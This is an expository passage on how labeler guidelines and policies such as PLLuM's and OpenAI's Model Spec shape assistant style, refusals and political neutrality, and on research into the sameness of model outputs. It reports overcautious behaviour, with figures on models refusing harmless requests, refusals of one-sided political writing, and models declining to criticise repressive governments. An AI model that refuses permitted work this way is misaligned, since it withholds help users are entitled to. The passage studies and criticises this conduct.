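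Still, the rule excludes many good answers. Suppose a student writes in slang that she has failed her driving test again and asks what to do. A warm, casual reply with sound advice would be competent Polish, and she might well prefer it, but a PLLuM labeler wouldn't be allowed to write it.

Polish verbs also show the speaker's gender in the past tense and the conditional. For "I would like", a man writes "chciałbym" and a woman "chciałabym". The guidelines recommend answers that avoid gendered forms. Where that is impossible, the model uses masculine forms, because the Polish noun "model" is masculine.

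Here a fixed default is clearly better than none, since an assistant that alternated would seem to change sex from one answer to the next. The choice of default is less obvious, because the Polish for "artificial intelligence", "sztuczna inteligencja", is a feminine noun, and the same kind of argument could have justified feminine forms. The model should switch to feminine forms if a user asks for them or a role requires them.

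### Opinions, reviews and comparisons

Labelers had to stay neutral on questions of taste. The guidelines give the example "Is coffee better than tea?" The expected answer is that it depends on individual preferences, that some people can't imagine life without coffee while others dislike it, and that both drinks are popular in Poland. The rule stops the assistant from recommending coffee to one user and tea to the next for no reason. It also excludes a playful choice, though few people would mind one.

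The example may discourage answers that the rule allows. "Coffee if you want something strong, tea if caffeine bothers you" takes no side and is more useful than the guide's sample answer. But Parmar and colleagues found that writers copy the wording of examples, so PLLuM's labelers may often have begun with "It depends on individual preferences" instead. The project also classes questions about the model's personal preferences as "adversarial", along with false premises and incomplete prompts.

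Labelers also had to avoid categorical statements, except about indisputable facts. On rules and ethical dilemmas, they were to write "in most societies it is not accepted", "one should not" or "it is better not to". They could write "it is not allowed" only if they cited a source, such as a dated regulation. This is good practice for legal questions, because regulations change, but on ethical questions the required wording can alter the content of the answer. "In most societies it is not accepted" is a claim about what people think. A labeler who wanted to write that cheating an elderly customer is wrong would have had to use that phrase or the milder "one should not". PLLuM's hedging is deliberate, whereas InstructGPT's was partly an accident of a rule about honesty.

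The same neutrality applies to reviews and comparisons. A review should present facts, such as a plot summary and the awards and sales figures that show a work's popularity, without a categorical evaluation. A comparison of two products, countries or people should describe factual differences and avoid evaluative statements. Labelers therefore don't have to agree on whether a film is good, and the training data contains fewer verdicts that the model might imitate without any basis.

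This rule makes reviews much less useful, because many people read them for the verdict. A newspaper critic's review would break it, and so would an answer that told someone choosing between two phones to "buy the cheaper one, because you won't notice the difference". Awards and sales figures aren't entirely neutral, since they reflect the judgement of juries and buyers.

Labelers also had to avoid crime, alcohol, drugs, violence and erotic content when they wrote examples of generated texts, which excluded most detective stories. This rule kept such content out of the demonstrations but did not teach the model to refuse requests for it.

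### Layout

Separate formatting guidelines cover headings, lists and their punctuation, spacing, bold and italic text, emoticons, citations, tables, formulas and code. Pęzik and colleagues list these topics but not the rules themselves. Answers use Markdown by default and LaTeX for formulas.

The published summary includes layouts for particular kinds of requests. A request for ideas gets a short introduction and then a list, preferably with a brief explanation of each item. A comparison opens with an introduction and closes with a summary. A quiz has at least five questions and an answer key. If a user asks for a list without giving a length, the answer should say how many items to expect, even if only "a few".

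Users benefit from answers that are easy to scan and that software displays correctly. Because each of these rules depends on the type of request, the dataset as a whole still contains lists, prose, tables and dialogues, but any one type of request usually has only one layout. Somebody who wants ideas for a rainy afternoon might be happy with two good suggestions in a single sentence, but the guidelines call for an introduction and a list. One small exception is programming, where labelers decided each time whether an answer needed a concluding sentence.

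### What labelers could vary

Like LIMA, PLLuM paired uniform answers with varied prompts. Prompts could be informal, take any tone, and use masculine or feminine forms. Labelers rephrased questions about the same topic to avoid repeating a pattern. Dialogues could be short or long, and could drop a subject and return to it later. The project has released 1,278 human-written examples, which cover 12 types, 126 subtypes and 34 topics, and include horoscopes, complaints and database schemas.

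The answers could vary too, if the prompt called for it. The data includes role-play, requests to rewrite a text in another style, and short invented conversations in a range of styles. It also includes *system prompts*, instructions at the start of a conversation that can set the model's style for the rest of it. A user can therefore get a particular style by asking for it, but somebody who would enjoy a less formal assistant may not realize they can ask for one if they have only seen the formal one.

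### Two rules for e-mails

Pęzik and colleagues describe one case in which a few examples settled a question of style. Polish style guides differ from English habits on two points of e-mail writing.

| Place in the e-mail | Polish norm | English habit |
|---|---|---|
| First word after "Szanowny Panie," ("Dear Sir,") | Lowercase: "chciałbym" | Capital: "Chciałbym" |
| End of the closing, before the signature | No comma: "Pozdrawiam" ("Regards") | Comma: "Pozdrawiam," |

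Early fine-tuned versions of PLLuM alternated between the two conventions. If a model made the two choices independently and picked each form half the time, only a quarter of its e-mails would follow both Polish norms. The Polish pretraining text contained good style guides for e-mails, but also real e-mails with non-standard spelling and inconsistent punctuation, so the model had learned both forms. Fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to make it follow these two rules and several others.

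This is an observation, not an experiment. Pęzik and colleagues don't report how often the models broke the rules before and after, or whether 20 examples would have worked as well. But the result is believable, because the model could already produce both forms, requests for e-mails are easy to recognize, and every example gave the same answer at the same two points. Six examples had been enough to improve LIMA's answers to requests with unusual structures. This ease of learning is also a reason for care, because a hundred e-mails that all happened to thank the reader in the same words would presumably have taught the model to repeat those words too.

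Knowledge of Poland was much harder to add. The team tested its models on 600 questions about Polish history, culture and language. Mistral-Nemo, an open model, scored 23.0 per cent in its developer's instruction-tuned version and 22.3 per cent when the PLLuM team fine-tuned the base model on its own instructions. When the team trained the base model on a large body of Polish text before fine-tuning it, the score was 56.3 per cent. Jan Kocoń, the project's science director, told Science in Poland that the project's texts, instructions and dialogues were a "Polish hat" for any other open model. The scores suggest that the texts contribute the most, but the test measured knowledge, not skills such as punctuating an e-mail properly.

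### English habits and Polish variety

Without Polish guidelines, a model writing in Polish would carry over conventions from the languages that dominate its training data, usually English. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of an e-mail in GPT-4's style that asks a professor for an appointment. The request is clear, but the e-mail opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds unnatural in Polish. It also breaks both rules in the table.

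A project that used such a model to write its demonstrations would train English habits into its own assistant. The guidelines therefore ban literal translation, and labelers who adapt English datasets are asked to change names, places and situations to Polish ones. These rules preserve differences between Polish and English writing that would otherwise shrink.

The same rules also exclude variation found among Polish writers. Both ways of capitalizing appear in real Polish e-mails, and Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge that people frequently ignore the comma rule, so the guidelines reject forms that many native speakers use. Pęzik and colleagues treat this as a question of proper usage, and their evidence for interference from English is good, but they don't count the lost variation as a drawback. It probably isn't one in an official letter, but the stray comma is harmless in a quick note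 to a colleague, and a model that never writes it has learned only the part of Polish usage that style manuals accept.

PLLuM's punctuation follows Polish norms, but its guidelines may let in a layout that owes more to existing chatbots than to earlier Polish writing. Pęzik and colleagues consider the style of chatbot answers a new register of language, which people who write instruction data now have to learn. An introduction, a list with a comment on each item and a closing summary would look familiar to ChatGPT users in any language. Some labelers also drafted dialogues with early PLLuM models, or consulted an open model called Mixtral for programming answers, though they had to check and correct the results.

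### How preference training brought English punctuation back

After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the models on preference data, and some of the English punctuation in e-mails returned. Pęzik and colleagues attribute this to the answers labelers chose from, which came from models trained mostly on English.

The ranking rules probably contributed. Labelers ranked four answers to each prompt by correctness and helpfulness, and considered language quality only when answers were otherwise close. If the most helpful e-mail contained an English comma, it still ranked first, and training rewarded the comma along with the rest of the e-mail. The project had therefore told labelers to give little weight to a rule it had taught the model in the previous stage. In the version of the data that Kocoń and colleagues describe, 96 per cent of the 57,374 pairs came from rankings. Labelers could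 write their own answer only when none of the four was satisfactory.

English preference data made the problem worse. Kocoń and colleagues compared models trained on English, Polish and mixed data. They dropped the mixture because it led to language mistakes, unnatural phrasing and answers that didn't fit Polish circumstances.

### Controversial prompts

The guidelines for demonstrations mostly avoid controversy. They instruct labelers to keep controversial and offensive topics out of dialogues, and their advice on neutrality is easier to apply to a topic like coffee than to politics. The project handled harder questions mainly through its preference data, which includes about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples. The questions include whether a mother is more important than a father and why vaccinations for dangerous diseases aren't mandatory in Poland. The second question has a false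 premise because Poland requires several childhood vaccinations, so an answer that only set out two sides of a debate would be wrong.

The project gave these prompts only to labelers from NASK who had extra training in ethics and safety. This spared the other labelers distressing material and put people with legal knowledge in charge of difficult cases. But it also meant that a smaller group, all from one institute, judged the questions on which Polish people probably disagree most.

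The team told models to be accurate, balanced and inclusive in some cases, and emotional and one-sided in others, to give labelers contrasting answers. When labelers rated single answers, they scored seven qualities from 1 to 5, including "fairness", which covered neutrality. The team then averaged the seven scores to decide which of two answers was better. A one-sided answer with 1 for fairness and 5 for everything else averages 4.4, so it beats an answer with 4 throughout. Fairness therefore affected the rankings only when answers were otherwise close. On paper, this gave labelers more freedom to prefer a biased answer about politics than they had when writing their own answers, even about tea.

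The team also used a language model to compare versions of PLLuM, with people correcting some of its scores. The model's instructions were stricter, and told it to rate a response as less safe if it involved "controversial topics, political ideologies or sensitive issues" that might lead to disagreement. The next sentence warns of harm when people treat such topics without respect, so the team may have meant to penalise only careless answers. But a judge that applied the first sentence literally would favour a model that avoided these topics altogether.

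Preference training made the models far more cautious. According to an automatic classifier, the largest PLLuM model gave unsafe answers to 70.7 per cent of 18,656 harmful prompts before the training and 0.8 per cent after it. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.4 to 5.2 per cent, and a version based on Mixtral refused 8.7 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the models' answers about politics are balanced, which OpenAI has made an explicit aim for ChatGPT.

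## ChatGPT: one policy for refusals and political questions

OpenAI published some of its rules for political questions on 16 February 2023, about three months after it released ChatGPT, when users were complaining that the answers were biased. The rules accompanied the post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023) describes them as a three-page document dated July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Kopytoff (2023) reports in *‘I can’t answer that’* that OpenAI updated its guidelines in December 2022.

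The rules were for "reviewers", OpenAI's word for labelers who rated possible answers to sample prompts, so they mainly affected preference data. According to OpenAI, the guidelines covered a few broad categories because nobody could write instructions for every possible request. The model had to generalize from the ratings. Staff met reviewers weekly to answer questions.

### What reviewers were told

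InstructGPT's labelers had put helpfulness first when they produced training data, even for harmful requests. The 2022 guidelines instead listed content that ChatGPT should refuse to produce. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, the list includes hate speech, harassment, the glorification of violence, incitement to self-harm, sexually arousing material and "content attempting to influence the political process". For pornography requests, the guidelines also specified the wording of the refusal, "I can't answer that".

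Reviewers had more room on "culture war" topics, such as abortion and transgender rights. The guidelines told them that the assistant should:

- offer to describe the views of some people and movements;
- break a politically loaded question into simpler factual ones where possible;
- write an argument for a position when a user asks for one, unless the position is inflammatory or dangerous;
- avoid siding with a party or judging a group to be good or bad.

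"Inflammatory or dangerous" meant promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as slavery or genocide. The assistant could describe historical figures' arguments for these, but could not argue for them in its own voice.

In one example from the guidelines, a user wants an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the assistant should write it "without qualifiers". Neutrality therefore applied to the assistant's own opinions, not to the texts it wrote for users. PLLuM's labelers had to leave the verdict out of a film review, whereas OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to favour a one-sided essay if the user wanted one.

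The rules sometimes conflict. Suppose a user asks for a letter urging her neighbours to vote for a school tax. Under one rule, the assistant should write the letter because she is asking for an argument. Under another, it should refuse because the letter is an attempt to influence the political process. Two conscientious reviewers could rate the same letter in opposite ways, unless somebody raised the problem at a weekly meeting. Even the fossil-fuel example is complicated, because air pollution from fossil fuels kills a great many people. The guidelines settle that case by specifying the answer, which is a good use of an example.

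### What ChatGPT did

In *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave Who Gets to Decide*, the blogger Boucher (2023) describes trying the fossil-fuel request the day after OpenAI published the guidelines. The answer he reports had two qualifiers, a disclaimer at the start about taking positions on controversial issues and a warning at the end about pollution and climate change. He also objected that a guideline from July 2022 revealed little about the current system.

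Other tests suggested that ChatGPT treated the political left and right differently. The Washington Times (2023) gave four pairs of requests.

| ChatGPT complied | ChatGPT refused, at least at first |
|---|---|
| A bill to defund the US immigration enforcement agency | A bill to fund a border wall |
| A bill to ban assault-style rifles | A bill to require a moment of silence in schools |
| A bill to protect abortion rights throughout pregnancy | A bill to ban most abortions |
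| A list of President Trump's "whoppers" | A list of President Biden's "whoppers" |

One pair like this proves little, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it refused 30 per cent of such requests, whichever side they favoured, then trying each request in a pair once would produce a left-leaning success and a right-leaning refusal 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Four pairs in a row would come out that way about once in 500 tries, so chance is a poor explanation unless the reporters tried many pairs and printed the most striking ones. The requests also differ in more than their politics. A bill on school prayer raises constitutional questions that a bill on immigration funding may not, though the newspaper says courts have repeatedly upheld moments of silence.

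Some of the differences didn't last. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed that in mid-April 2023 ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not one about Trump. By early May it would write both.

OpenAI said its guidelines explicitly barred reviewers from favouring any political group, and that any biases that emerged were "bugs, not features". This is consistent with the tests, because a model can still be biased when its guidelines are neutral. The model had also learned from vast amounts of internet text, and reviewers rated answers to only a sample of prompts. If many reviewers thought cautious answers were safer, the model could have learned to add disclaimers that the guidelines ruled out.

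### When instructions leave gaps

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI researchers Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that labelers with underspecified instructions fell back on personal habits. When ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Vague instructions could also produce judgmental refusals. To fix such problems, the researchers might have to collect new rankings or have people redo the old ones.

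This failure differs from the disagreements in the OpenAssistant and Anthropic data. The labelers who liked the hotline number may have agreed closely with one another. Neither an agreement score nor a check by a reviewer in the same country would have revealed the problem.

Mu and colleagues responded by breaking a good refusal into small statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "it contains an apology", "it declines the request" and "it judges the user". Their rules specified which combinations were ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A direct request for dangerous help called for a short apology and a refusal, a message from someone in distress called for a more sympathetic reply, and a harmless request called for a normal answer.

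A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true of an answer, and the researchers added the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here R_help is the ordinary reward for answer y to prompt x, φᵢ is the estimated probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is the weight of that statement. Suppose that when the model should refuse a request, declining earns 2 points, a brief apology 1 point and a judgemental remark −3. A refusal with a brief apology then gets 3 points from the rules, or 0 if it also includes a judgemental remark. A developer can change the policy by editing the statements or rules and refitting the weights, without asking people to rank thousands of answers again.

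The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on human rankings for safety. They gave each model an F1 score that combined how reliably it avoided unsafe answers with how reliably it avoided refusing harmless requests. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1 out of 100, and the one trained on human rankings scored 91.7. Most of the points the second model lost were for refusing too often.

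The result shows that detailed rules can work better than people given loose instructions, but not that they work better than people given equally detailed ones. It also concerns refusals, whose parts are unusually easy to list. A grader can easily check whether a response contains an apology, but checking whether it represents both sides fairly would be much harder, because the grader would first have to decide what the sides are.

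### From labeler guidelines to the Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published a much fuller set of rules, the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI intended it to guide researchers and data labelers who produce data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process of ranking and reward modelling used to train InstructGPT. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on documents it had used. It was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the text.

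The emphasis later moved away from labelers. The *Model Spec* of October 2025 consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that its main audience is nevertheless human, and lists OpenAI's employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The list leaves out labelers, which suggests that the document has become more of a public policy than a working manual. The text also has to explain more, because a model trained on it can't ask what an instruction means, as a labeler can in a chat room.

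The rules have also grown longer. The 2022 excerpt filled three pages, while TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* covers the February 2025 version. Some old problems remain, including InstructGPT's trouble with false premises. In August 2026, OpenAI again clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

### Which rules a user can change

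The *Model Spec* assigns each rule a level of authority. These levels determine which instruction takes precedence when OpenAI, a developer building a product on the model, and a user give conflicting instructions. OpenAI distinguishes roughly three cases.

| Kind of rule | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refuse to help make a bomb | No instruction from a user or developer |
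| User-level default | Be truthful and objective | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | An explicit instruction, or cues in the conversation |

The model may therefore answer more casually when a user writes in slang, even if she hasn't asked it to. It should not change its account of the facts when her messages reveal strong political opinions, unless she explicitly asks it to argue from her side. OpenAI's guidelines are looser about style than PLLuM's, which made formality the rule even for informal questions. The two are about equally strict about adapting to a user's political opinions.

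The default tone is direct, without flattery, and as warm and professional as the context calls for. OpenAI keeps adjusting how its models apply this tone. According to its release notes, updates in March 2026 cut back on caveats and on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and one in May reduced bullet points. In January it changed the default personality of one model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to be more conversational. OpenAI labels this a system prompt update, so it apparently changed the tone of every default conversation with that model by editing text, without the new demonstrations or rankings of labelers, 40 of whom once had to learn the style.

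Refusals have become less rigid too. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that tests models against their developers' published rules, quotes an OpenAI rule that refusals should be brief and never preachy. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. Someone who asks how to pick a particular lock might get a general explanation of how locks work. This is usually more useful than "I can't answer that" but harder to standardize, because two good answers can give different amounts of detail.

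The default on contested questions is an objective point of view. The version that TechRadar quotes calls for answers "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". This doesn't always mean giving two sides. In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether Black lives matter, and the approved answer is an unequivocal yes, followed by an explanation of the slogan and the movement. TechRadar was less satisfied with how the document handles the follow-up "Don't all lives matter?"

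The examples are important here because "significant" and "reliable" require judgement. The *Model Spec* usually gives a good and a bad answer to a prompt near the boundary of a rule. In a case that OpenAI reproduces, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, and the bad one first raises ethical questions. The examples are also meant to show the desired style, so OpenAI is at least deliberate about the phrasing it teaches through them.

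OpenAI openly wants less variation. A model rarely has information about who is asking or why, and its reasoning could lead to different conclusions in similar cases. OpenAI explains that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts" and makes the model's behaviour easier to understand.

### Checking the model against the rules

A written policy makes it possible to test whether a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios that OpenAI built for this purpose. The company reports that its newer models comply better, but acknowledges that older models are at a small disadvantage because the tests use recent policies.

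OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* divides political bias into five kinds: belittling the user's view (for instance, by putting the user's words in scare quotes), amplifying that view, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. Each is easier to look for than "bias" in general. But one-sided coverage counts only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so graders must first decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and a grader who gets that wrong can give a biased model a perfect score.

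Outside tests have found that OpenAI's systems don't all restrict the same topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1's refusals centred on Wikipedia articles about US political figures, most often Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. GPT-5 refused most often in the category of politics and government. OpenAI's separate moderation tool most often flagged topics that are sensitive in China, such as the one-child policy, usually for violence. The tools needn't match exactly, because a filter may reasonably flag an accurate account of violence that a chatbot should be willing to discuss. But users can't easily tell which tool caused a refusal.

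### Asking the public

In 2023 OpenAI promised to seek public input on ChatGPT's defaults. In August 2025 it published a study in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked four possible answers to each difficult prompt by personal preference. Participants gave reasons, could mark any answer as unacceptable, and recorded whether they thought the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture. OpenAI checked their choices against the *Model Spec*.

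In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the study was descriptive annotation, which OpenAI then used to revise a prescriptive document. Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. The following month OpenAI announced several changes to the *Model Spec* based on the study, including clearer wording in the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking.

A study like this can find rules that most people dislike. It is less useful where people are evenly split, because the *Model Spec* still has to contain one default. If 55 per cent of participants prefer an answer that takes no position and 45 per cent want a frank opinion, the revised rule will probably be the same as if everyone had preferred the first. The released judgements record this disagreement, which ChatGPT's default answer does not reflect.

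### The case for one policy

Inconsistent refusals are worse than inconsistent style. Suppose that for a certain kind of borderline request, 60 per cent of labelers' demonstrations refuse and 40 per cent answer. A model that reproduces this mixture refuses 60 per cent of the time, so a user who tries in three separate conversations has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.6³). Always refusing or always answering would be better, because the mixture turns away most people who ask once but rewards those who keep trying, which is the wrong result if the request is dangerous.

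A single policy also helps ChatGPT treat users equally. If two students ask for essays on opposite sides of the abortion debate and only one gets help, the other has a fair complaint. This can happen if the outcome depends on which labelers rated similar prompts.

A single policy also makes it clearer who is responsible. When reviewers work from written rules and the result is objectionable, the company has to defend either the rule or its failure to enforce it. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that technology companies must be accountable for policies that "stand up to scrutiny". Publishing the rules also helps outsiders. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first *Model Spec* because people could now tell whether ChatGPT's odd behaviour was intended or a side effect. Boucher needed the rules to show that the fossil-fuel answer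 broke them.

This advantage depends on publishing the rules in force. The 2022 guidelines were an outdated excerpt, and OpenAI told CIO Dive that it had to consider the risk of users "gaming" its systems if it shared more. The *Model Spec* is a large improvement, although its February 2025 version states that the public text may omit some details of the policy.

### The case against it

A single policy makes one answer to a disputed question the default for everyone. The Verge asked whether ChatGPT should argue that climate change is part of a natural cycle just because a vocal minority believes it, and whether OpenAI should be the one to separate misinformation from controversial opinion. A rule about "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" gives a reasonable answer on climate science, where the evidence is strong. But people disagree about abortion and immigration partly because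 their values differ, and no source is reliable about values in the way a source can be about climate science.

Some people object when a model declines to take sides. One reader, commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, argued that a model should always be upfront about what it thinks and make clear when it is trying to persuade. This objection is serious if the model has been trained towards an opinion that it doesn't disclose. But an assistant that volunteers its views to a very large number of people could shift public opinion in one direction, which seems the greater danger.

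Uniform mistakes are also harder to notice than scattered ones. If only some labelers refuse to criticize a government, the disagreement may prompt someone to ask what the rule should be, but if all of them refuse, nothing in the data looks wrong. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism of governments and leaders around the world. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was repressive. The Board concludes that the answers reinforce the laws and customs of countries that restrict speech, whether or not the developers intended this. The cause is probably the training text, though an ordinary rule about respecting local law or avoiding insults to public figures could have the same effect. Users in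 freer countries would then be subject to another country's speech restrictions without knowing it.

OpenAI warned in a 2023 post that a "single, monolithic AI system" would conflict with its commitment to avoid undue concentration of power, and promised to let users customize ChatGPT within broad limits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted people to eventually be able to write a few pages about their values for the model to follow. Boucher was unconvinced by limits "defined by society", since OpenAI hadn't said which society or how it would define them.

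So far, users can customize ChatGPT's style more than its other behavior. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and instructions, and notes that they don't change the facts. Users can also ask for a one-sided argument, as they could under the 2022 guidelines. OpenAI has a good reason not to let everyone choose the model's politics, because an assistant that always agrees with its user would, in the company's words, "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

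## What happens to variety after training

Guidelines affect what labelers write, but users see only the trained model's answers. To measure how much those answers vary, researchers give the model the same prompt many times and compare the results.

### Measuring variety

Suppose two models each write ten metaphors about time. Six of Model A's are the same sentence comparing time to a river, three are the same sentence comparing it to a thief, and one compares it to a weaver. Model B writes ten different sentences, all comparing time to a river.

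- *Distinct answers.* This is a count of different texts. Model A has 3 and model B has 10.
- *Entropy.* A person or a language model sorts the answers by idea, and the shares (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for model A) go into the entropy formula. Model A gets 1.30 bits, about as much as 2.5 equally common ideas would give. Model B gets 0.
- *Semantic similarity.* A program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same, and researchers usually average it over all pairs. If identical sentences score 1, different sentences about the same idea 0.9, and sentences about different ideas 0.7, model A averages 0.82 and model B 0.90.

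So model B is more varied on the first measure and less varied on the other two. None of them accounts for the quality of the answers, so a model that wrote ten lines of unrelated nonsense would score very high on all three.

### Two early cases

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was an early example of a model with narrow outputs. OpenAI trained it on demonstrations and on samples that labelers had rated highly, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that people first blamed for the narrowing. The narrowing therefore didn't require reinforcement learning. Labelers' preferences may still have contributed, because keeping only highly rated samples favours whatever labelers like.

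In another early study, Padmakumar and He compared people who wrote essays with help from GPT-3 to people who used InstructGPT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people produce less diverse content when they write with models trained to suit human preferences. InstructGPT went through three more stages of training than GPT-3, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

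### Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured sameness on a much larger scale. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8.

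Different models also produced similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two models in the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

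These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they offer this range as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would score higher even if their ideas differed.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scoring above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers therefore look unusually alike, but much less so than the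 comparison with unrelated requests implies.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's main example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Among answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent used weaving. This is a poor fit for two clusters, but the answers still varied little. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models, so answers on other topics may vary more.

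Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might often choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left the results out.

The similarity measure may also miss much of what guidelines control. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model's style therefore barely affects the score when the topics differ, although it might matter more when the topics are the same. An assistant could be formal in every answer, or never use a stray comma, without this measure detecting it.

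Different prompts can recover some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were better.

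### People's preferences and models' answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared models with people on the values in their answers rather than the wording. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two with opposing values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

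Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from international surveys of values, either secular, rational values versus traditional, religious ones, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. For instance, if a user is struggling with a loss, one answer might appeal to their faith, while another says that healing takes time.

The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, these averages were spread widely around the middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and a language model scored their answers on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner.

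The paper's headline figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41 per cent of human preferences. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of two contrasts and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore a rough measure of how many people fall within the models' range, and doesn't mean people would like 41 per cent of the models' answers.

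Part of the spread among people is probably noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two contrasts, each person saw only about seven for each. The average score of someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The main analysis also leaves out the cases where people chose Llama's default answer, meaning a model had given them what they wanted. But noise in people's choices can't explain why 21 models ended up in the same corner.

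This narrowness also limits what a model can learn from preference data. If a model offers four secular answers, a labeler who wants a religious one can't choose it, however loose the guidelines are. When models generated four answers independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer. The figure rose to 60 per cent when the researchers asked a model to write four answers together and make them represent "diverse values".

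The same method also made it easier to train models towards particular values. Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose the answers that best fitted a given value, then fine-tuned models on those choices. In comparisons with the original models, the fine-tuned models won about half the time when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, and about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when a model had written the candidates together.

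Zhang and colleagues then used this approach to collect *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

### Rival causes of sameness

Preference training can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. By a standard result, the ideal model is

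p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with a list, and raters prefer the list 60 per cent of the time. In a standard reward model, this preference gives lists a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of about 57, and the trained model opens with a list 98 per cent of the time. Users would almost never see the prose that 40 per cent of raters might have preferred. In the earlier example of OpenAssistant's votes, the same preference raised lists only to 57 per cent.

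Raters may also prefer familiar text. If familiarity adds α log p₀(y | x) to the reward, the formula raises p₀ to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α and β both at 0.1, the power is 2, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The more common kind of answer would make up a larger share of responses even if raters considered both kinds equally good apart from familiarity.

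Chat template markers may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format* found that models gave more varied answers without them, possibly because models learn to associate the markers with a narrow range of responses. Training on answers from a few stronger models can pass on any lack of variety in those models' answers.

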